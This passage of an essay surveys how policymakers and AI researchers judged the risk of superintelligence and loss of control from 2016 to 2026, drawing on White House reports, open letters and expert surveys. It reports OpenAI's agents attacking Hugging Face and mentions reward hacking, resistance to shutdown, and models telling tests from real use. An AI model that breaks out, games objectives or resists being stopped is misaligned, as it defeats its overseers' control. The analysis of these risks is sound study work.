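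The National Science and Technology Council recommended that a federal subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. It warned that this would become harder if competition made the companies more secretive. Large language models have since passed the translation test easily and replaced many of the separate methods in use in 2016. So at least some of the warning signs the researchers described have already appeared, well within the 20 years that Holdren and Smith thought safe.

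Obama also relied on early warning. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on controlling very capable AI, collects his remarks to *Wired* and extracts from public comments. Obama says that general AI is a reasonably long way off and that he has told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thinks it is somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show it approaching. If people can see it coming over three or five decades, he says, "our kids, or our grandkids" will be able to "figure it out". This assumes a long time between seeing the problem and needing a solution, which a benchmark cannot guarantee.

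British legislators reached a conclusion similar to the White House's that month. In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science.

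### What each side asked for in 2016

The White House invited public comments in June 2016 and received 161. MIRI picked out passages about safety and long-term outcomes, so its selection shows what several influential bodies wanted but not how opinion divided among all 161 comments.

AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but gave no figures. It thought successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into believing that machines had general intelligence. The AI special interest group of the ACM, another computer science society, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and blamed the press for featuring "celebrity non-experts".

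Neither society opposed safety work. AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, because it considered losing control of an AI system "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, a concern very close to Wiener's in 1960. The ACM group pointed out that people who overrate AI may use it carelessly.

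The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI, arguing that they depend on machines becoming sentient. Nate Soares, who wrote one of MIRI's submissions, gave much the same answer as Dafoe and Russell, that the worry was a machine pursuing badly chosen goals "all too well".

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better objection. It argued that officials should not speak as though the risk were known, because nobody could quantify it. That is a fair rule for official language, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. Niskanen also took comfort from private efforts such as OpenAI, then a nonprofit, though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten years later.

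On the other side, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four "shovel ready" research topics:

- Scalable oversight means getting a system to behave as if people were watching closely when they can check it only rarely.
- Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- Research on reward hacking aims to keep a system from finding a shortcut that satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose.
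- Value learning means working out what people want without asking them directly, even though they are not perfectly rational.

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, made a milder request. He thought it would matter "over the very long term" that AI systems understand what their users value, and that public money could help researchers start working on this early. Manuel Beltran of Boeing was more worried, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

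*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, also included scalable oversight and reward hacking among its five problems. Google recommended the paper in its submission, and the National Science and Technology Council quoted its running example of a cleaning robot, which might disable its own vision so that it wouldn't find any mess. Bostrom's colleagues reached these topics by thinking about superintelligence, while Google was thinking about better products. This overlap supports the "same policies" claim more strongly than anything the council itself offered.

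People disagreed more about method. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told a White House workshop that the best protection against unforeseen results was extensive testing, in which developers list the bad outcomes and write tests to rule each one out. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought it reckless to build superintelligent machines to see what happens. He wanted a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone ran it, even in a test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, added that people cannot reliably think of what they have forgotten, which means a list like Moore's may be incomplete.

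There was no such disagreement about regulation. Soares recommended against broad regulatory intervention, and MIRI called the White House's recommendations on AGI reasonable. In 2016, the people most afraid of superintelligence were mainly asking for research grants, which sceptics who already favoured safety engineering had little reason to oppose. The claim that both groups should want the same policies was easy to believe because they already wanted nearly the same ones. It would be harder to believe once the worried group asked for expensive measures that made sense only if its fears were justified.

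### The letters of 2015, 2023 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015. Press coverage focused on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but Russell, Bostrom, Horvitz, Selman and Yann LeCun also signed. The signatories endorsed more research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that it does what people want, and agreed that there was already concrete work to do. The letter mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so LeCun could sign it without contradicting himself. It is good evidence that people on both sides of the dispute supported safety research, but it doesn't show that the signatories feared superintelligence.

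The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign.

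The signatories presumably thought the probability of extinction was too high to ignore. The sentence gives no figure, date or remedy, so someone who put the risk at one per cent and someone who put it at fifty could both sign it. Signatories also didn't have to say what they would give up to reduce the risk. Several of them were competing with each other to build the systems in question and continued to do so after signing.

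*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI unless there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. People of very different political views signed it. People who regard superintelligence as harmless or impossible have little reason to support a ban, so the two sides clearly differ on this policy.

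The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 asked for less, but they were closer to the work, as employees of the leading AI companies. They published it a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. That day, akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August and names Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter as companies.

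Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the letter explains how control might be lost. The signatories' employers plan to automate AI research and believe they could be close to doing so. The signatories saw a real risk that progress would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Good made essentially the same argument in 1959 about machines that design better machines, when nobody knew how to build one.

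The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately reported that they wanted tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", whereas CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a demand to slow down. A signatory might oppose any slowdown today and still want the means to carry one out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took much the same position after the attack, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum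 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The list doesn't show what share of employees agree with the letter, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. But the signatories know these systems well, and many of them would presumably lose money if development slowed, which makes them more credible than outsiders with nothing at stake. The companies' endorsements are less convincing, because supporting work on a way to slow development doesn't hurt them until somebody uses it.

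### The International AI Safety Reports

Governments have also commissioned a regular summary of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it with advice from a panel that some 30 countries helped to nominate. In the first full edition (January 2025), Bengio and colleagues found broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted to address it because the harm would be so severe.

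The second edition, published in February 2026, still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It added that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Both editions came out before the incidents of summer 2026.

In 2016, the White House believed experts agreed that general AI was a long way off, and so felt able to set the question aside. Bengio and colleagues later found no consensus about the years ahead. They did not conclude that loss of control was likely, but a government that accepts their account can no longer assume it has decades to prepare.

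### A survey of national security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, put the question to people who might have to act on a warning. The institute invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and the median length of service was ten years.

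The sample was not representative, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that it may contain too many people who already see AI as an important issue. More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute supported and partnered on the survey. The survey closed just before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the answers are not a reaction to it.

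The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains by 2038, though 20 respondents said the latter would never happen. Holdren and Smith had considered human-level AI very unlikely within a 20-year period that includes 2032.

Respondents gave a median probability of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, so respondents disagreed widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misstates the result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting this to happen. The lead author went further at the launch event, where she described respondents as "very confident" that it would, as quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and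 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A median of 33 per cent means that at least half of the respondents thought it more likely not to happen.

It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below one per cent, and only 26 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many must have thought that AI could escape control without killing people on that scale. They may have pictured an uncontrolled system that does limited damage, or one that someone eventually shuts down. In either case, the 33 per cent is not an estimate of existential risk.

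The finding that the institute publicised most also needs careful interpretation. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 per cent put the probability of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. That is about 34 people, or under a third of the whole sample. The 61 per cent includes the 16 per cent whose two answers fell in the same range, so only 45 per cent gave a probability clearly above their own limit.

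The practitioners surveyed did not generally share Obama's confidence in 2016 that people would see general AI coming and work out what to do. Asked whether reliable signs would come before an AGI-like system, 39 per cent were confident, five per cent were very confident and 39 per cent were sceptical. Several respondents added that the government had no procedure for turning a warning into a decision. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an autonomous system that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 48 per cent of those who answered said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

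However, they were not preoccupied with superintelligence. When they ranked the threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 per cent for people gradually ceding agency to AI. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy. Another thought the government could improve its capabilities "independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI", which is close to the White House's position in 2016.

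### Official policy in 2026

The US military no longer assumes that the right policy is the same either way. The Pentagon declared in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defence officials were by then using the term alignment, and they treated it as something to trade against speed. But whether that is a good trade depends on how bad imperfect alignment could be, which the council in 2016 thought officials didn't have to decide.

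When the practitioners were asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 per cent chose an even balance, 27 per cent leaned towards speed, and 32 per cent leaned towards safety or strongly preferred it.

Loss of control also appears in official planning elsewhere. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists an existential threat from "rogue superintelligence" alongside cyberattacks and the economic cost of adopting AI too slowly. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a workshop also called AI National Security Scenarios, according to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*, but the workshop's recommendations were meant to stimulate discussion and are not binding on the Canadian government.

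In September 2026 the White House adopted the term "super intelligence". After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported that month. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", under which the companies accept internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

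In ten years American officials have gone from giving superintelligence less than a page to naming an accord after it, but the measures have changed much less. An external auditor would also help catch ordinary failures, so even someone who agreed with Niskanen that doomsday belongs in science fiction could support one. In that sense the accord is still the kind of policy the council recommended in 2016, worth having whether or not the fears are justified. The employees who signed in July asked for the means to slow AI development if it starts to outrun human control. The accord gives the government no such means, and the talks with China have so far produced only a channel through which the two countries might one day discuss slowing down.

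## The surveys of 2012 to 2016 and the quarrel over them

When AAAI told the White House in 2016 that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, it gave no figures. It could have cited two existing surveys. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and AAAI itself had sent some of its fellows a single question on behalf of Oren Etzioni in March 2016. That autumn Etzioni used his results to argue against Bostrom's book, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell accused him of misreading them.

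### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided terms such as "AGI" and "singularity", which they thought would tie the questionnaire to one camp. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Respondents could also tick "never".

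Respondents answered two more questions on the assumption that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. They also divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. The second had attended two conferences on AGI that he and Bostrom hosted in Oxford in December 2012. The third belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

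| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 13% | 6% |
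| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 13% | 18% |

People usually quote the bottom row, but it is weighted heavily towards attendees of the AGI conferences, who sent 72 of the 170 replies. The overall median year for even odds of HLMI is 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The overall mean is later, at 2081, because an answer could be centuries after the median but not centuries before it. Both averages exclude the seven people who said HLMI would never reach even odds.

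The groups differed more about danger. Müller and Bostrom report an overall chance of about one in three (31 per cent) of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The most-cited authors put it at 21 per cent and gave 60 per cent to the two good outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in speculative fields put the probability of catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and those in ordinary technical research at around 7 per cent. The 31 per cent is not an estimate of existential risk, because "on balance bad" could also cover mass unemployment.

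Respondents also disagreed about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. The median estimate of its likelihood within 30 years of HLMI was 90 per cent among AGI conference attendees and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, summarised expert opinion in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* using only the most-cited group, so he reported an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 18 per cent. This was the fairer choice, though it made his own case look weaker. He added that people who build search engines and military drones are not experts in long-term forecasting, and that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than the scientists did. Müller and Bostrom were also cautious about the dates, saying that they aimed to "gauge the perception" and that predictions of AI tend to put it about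 25 years away, whenever they are made.

### Etzioni's one question

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published the results of his survey in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that the anonymous survey went to 193 AAAI fellows, whom the association honours for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

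Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25 per cent) chose never.

The same answers can be summarised in two very different ways. Of the 80 fellows, 54 expected superintelligence, but not within 25 years. Adding them to the 20 who said never gives 74 fellows, or 92.5 per cent, who did not expect it within 25 years. Adding them to the 6 who expected it sooner gives 60, or 75 per cent, who thought it would come. Etzioni stressed how far off the fellows thought superintelligence was. Dafoe and Russell replied that he could as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI "inevitable". That would also have been an exaggeration, since someone can expect a thing without thinking it inevitable.

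Neither figure measures how many fellows saw a threat. A fellow who chose 10 to 25 years might have been looking forward to superintelligence, and one who chose more than 25 might have been as worried as Russell, who gave that answer. Only "never" rules out fear of superintelligence, and even the 20 people who chose it could have worried about less capable machines. From the answers alone, the number who feared superintelligence could be anything from none to 60. People's dates don't help much in guessing that number either, because Slate Star Codex reported in 2017 that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

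### Dafoe and Russell's reply, and Etzioni's

Etzioni had complained that Bostrom's "main source of data on the advent of human-level intelligence" was opinion surveys. According to his article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell answered that he had it backwards, because Müller and Bostrom had asked leading researchers about harm, while Etzioni had asked no one about it.

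They also claimed that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This may well be true, but the published tables contain only averages, and an average of 21 per cent could come from many people near that figure or from a few very pessimistic ones. With 29 respondents, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

Their claim that the two surveys agree is better supported. The most-cited authors gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's survey, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. So most people who held such views would have chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the survey medians put too little probability on later dates. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, also noted that the results were similar.

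The two surveys agree less on "never". A quarter of Etzioni's fellows chose it, whereas only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. The fellows were asked about a much higher level of machine ability, which may explain the whole gap. People who thought the idea was confused may also have been less willing to answer Müller and Bostrom.

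Etzioni had also argued that gloomy predictions neglect the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They pointed out that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears beneath their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about the risk of AI with data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He said that all three of them thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on the rest and "time will tell".

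Etzioni's reply was gracious but did not answer the main objection. He had new data on when senior researchers expected superintelligence, and nobody disputed the numbers. But he kept treating them as evidence about risk, without explaining how predicted dates could show that few people saw a threat.

### Who answered and who was asked

Most of the people invited to take part in either survey did not reply. In Etzioni's survey, 113 fellows did not. If all of them would have answered "never" or "more than 25 years", the share who did not expect superintelligence within 25 years would rise to 97 per cent, and if none of them would have, it would fall to 38 per cent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but we can't determine it from the replies alone.

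Both surveys also mentioned Bostrom's book to the people they questioned, which could have affected who replied. Etzioni's question began with Bostrom's name, when the book was famous and contested. Müller and Bostrom told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in a forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its title. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. He wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

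To test for the problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki conference and 17 from the group of most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third expected it later than the median of his or her group. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that three replies were too few to be confident. A bigger difficulty is that the other 25 still did not answer, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did would presumably be among them.

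We can at least calculate how much non-response could matter for the most-cited group. If all 71 people who did not reply would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, including them would lower the average from 8 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. That is a large drop, but 2 per cent is still a high chance of existential catastrophe.

Later surveyors did more to address bias in who replied. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) explained that her team's invitations mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered payment, so that researchers could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. Nearly four times as many people ignored the survey as answered it, and she said that nobody knew what they thought. For a survey run in 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares respondents with non-respondents and finds that respondents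 had weaker citation records and were more likely to work in academia, but finds no worrying bias overall. That is a much fuller check than three extra emails, although it compares careers, not opinions. Some objectors still decline to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, who turned down a later survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

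The other weakness of Müller and Bostrom's survey was its choice of groups. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted, and AGI attendees had already decided that the subject was worth their time. Respondents at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary were much more sceptical. Asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of the 123 respondents said in more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. "Every aspect" is a harder test than "most human professions", so we can't attribute the whole difference to the audience.

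The best evidence of what eminent researchers thought in the mid-2010s therefore comes from the 29 most-cited authors and the 80 AAAI fellows, at most 109 people. Only the 29 authors answered a question about danger. Both groups were senior by design, so their answers don't show what younger researchers believed.

### The window that closed in March 2026

The period in Etzioni's first option, "in the next 10 years", ended in March 2026. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that September that superintelligence "hasn't been achieved". None of the 80 fellows had chosen this option, so all of them were right about the first decade.

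This doesn't help us decide which of the fellows was right about anything else, because those who said 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years and never all predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. It also doesn't show that Etzioni was right and Bostrom wrong, since Bostrom had not predicted superintelligence by 2026. People whose forecasts were correct can still have been very surprised by the pace of progress. Yoshua Bengio has admitted that he expected a wait of decades or even centuries, and he now thinks a few years might be enough, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

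The next window runs until March 2041, and only six fellows chose it. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has declared that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, 74 of the 80 fellows were wrong. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2041, it will still be unclear which of the other two groups, of 54 and 20 fellows, was right. The survey also doesn't show how many fellows thought superintelligence dangerous.

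### Rival lists of eminent names

Before Etzioni's survey, much of the public argument over expert opinion consisted of quotations. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam complained in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. He then quoted four AI researchers, all of them dismissive: Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about trading algorithms and power grids but called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic.

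The blogger Scott Alexander answered that month with his own list, limited to prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, an extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. He found ten contemporary researchers, including Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

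Alexander's list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, though one name would have been enough to do that. It can't show how common the worry was, because he looked for people who had expressed it and did not count those who hadn't. Naam's four names have the same defect. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended Alexander's article as a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions, but his selection rule made a comprehensive review impossible. Grace later pointed out that readers of such collections don't know how many names there are in total, or which views are more likely to get into print.

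The "or both" in Alexander's rule also let in people who expected superhuman machines soon but did not fear them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Counting him among the worried mistakes a short timeline for concern. A year later, Etzioni made the reverse mistake when he took long timelines to mean a lack of concern.

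A short quotation can also make someone look more committed to a side than they are. When asked to clarify his position, LeCun, one of Naam's sceptics, said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very distant. Alexander worried that his own list would suggest a field split into believers and sceptics, when most people on both sides wanted a few researchers to start work and nobody to panic.

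Such lists still appear. In September 2026 the International Business Times listed five people who warn that AI could drive humans extinct, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relied on other experts, including Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies". But Vermeer and his colleagues had also written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

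Etzioni would still go on the sceptics' list. In October 2026 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who thinks people will probably lose control of superintelligent machines if the race to build them continues unchecked. In *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni 2026), he disputes Tegmark's view that the summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents was a case of rogue AI and blames human error. But the two agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

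## Later surveys of AI researchers

The surveys before 2016 had reached few leading researchers and many people who had chosen to attend conferences on AGI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on the long term. It has now run four such surveys with very similar questions, so its series is the best record of how opinion in the field has changed.

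### Four waves of one survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first wave of the survey, from 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from a Hungarian news account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

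All four waves defined HLMI as machines that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers only "most human professions", so the dates from the two projects are not comparable.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Year with even odds of HLMI | Year with even odds that machines can do all occupations | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
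|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 20% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% (broad question) | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% (broad), 5% or 10% (direct) | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (broad), 5% or 10% (direct) | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (direct) | 72% |

For the broad question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and split a total probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The direct questions, which AI Impacts added in 2022, were about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

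In 2016, AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and eight years later they expected it in 18. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the expected date moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts also invited researchers from more venues in 2023, going from two conferences to six conferences and journals, but respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

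The surveys covered the step from HLMI to superintelligence separately. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years, up from 50 per cent in 2016. A researcher who held the median views of 2023 would therefore put the chance of superintelligence by 2077 at 30 per cent or more (half of 60 per cent, plus something for the cases in which HLMI comes after 2047). That estimate is much higher than the AI100 panel's "probably" impossible would suggest, but it still leaves considerable doubt.

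Portfolio reports that the 2024 wave probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers were also nearly two years old by the time they came out, so they don't cover researchers' reactions to the incidents of summer 2026.

### Every task and every occupation

In each wave, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The second group's answers were decades later, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

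An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. A researcher who gives even odds to HLMI by 2047 should therefore give at least even odds to the automation of all occupations by then. But in 2023 the even-odds date for occupations was 2116, which is 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

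AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, and the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The difference in their answers must therefore come mainly from how the questions were asked, which is called a framing effect.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the two forecasts, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a later date for occupations, although respondents would have to think such a disruption quite likely for this to explain a gap this large. Second, before the question about all occupations, respondents predicted when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail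 salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

A smaller change of wording also shifted the forecast date for HLMI. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, and in 2023 their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

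An official who asks when AI researchers expect machines to match people could thus get an answer of 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The trend is more trustworthy because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022. Since 2016, the date for tasks has moved 19 years earlier and the date for occupations 38 years earlier, with a temporary shift later in between.

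### Five per cent or ten

The most quoted result of the series is researchers' estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer to the most general version of the direct question was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, so concern appears to have doubled in 14 months.

The medians don't show that concern doubled between 2023 and 2024. People give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent as soon as half of the respondents choose 10 or more. Across the three versions of the direct question, about 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent did in 2024, so a shift of four or five points doubled the median. The distribution is also lopsided. In 2024 the mean was 18 per cent, because 26 per cent of respondents put the probability at 25 per cent or more.

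The answers to the three versions are inconsistent in another way. One version was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment at any time, and another was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The second is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet in 2023, 51 per cent of respondents gave the special case at least a 10 per cent chance, while 47 per cent gave the general case at least that chance. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to treat the numbers as precise.

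The surveys show that worry about extinction extends beyond a few alarmed researchers. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Of those asked, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers must think both that the public is worried for the wrong reasons and that the risk is not negligible.

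### Russell's argument, and whether to work on it now

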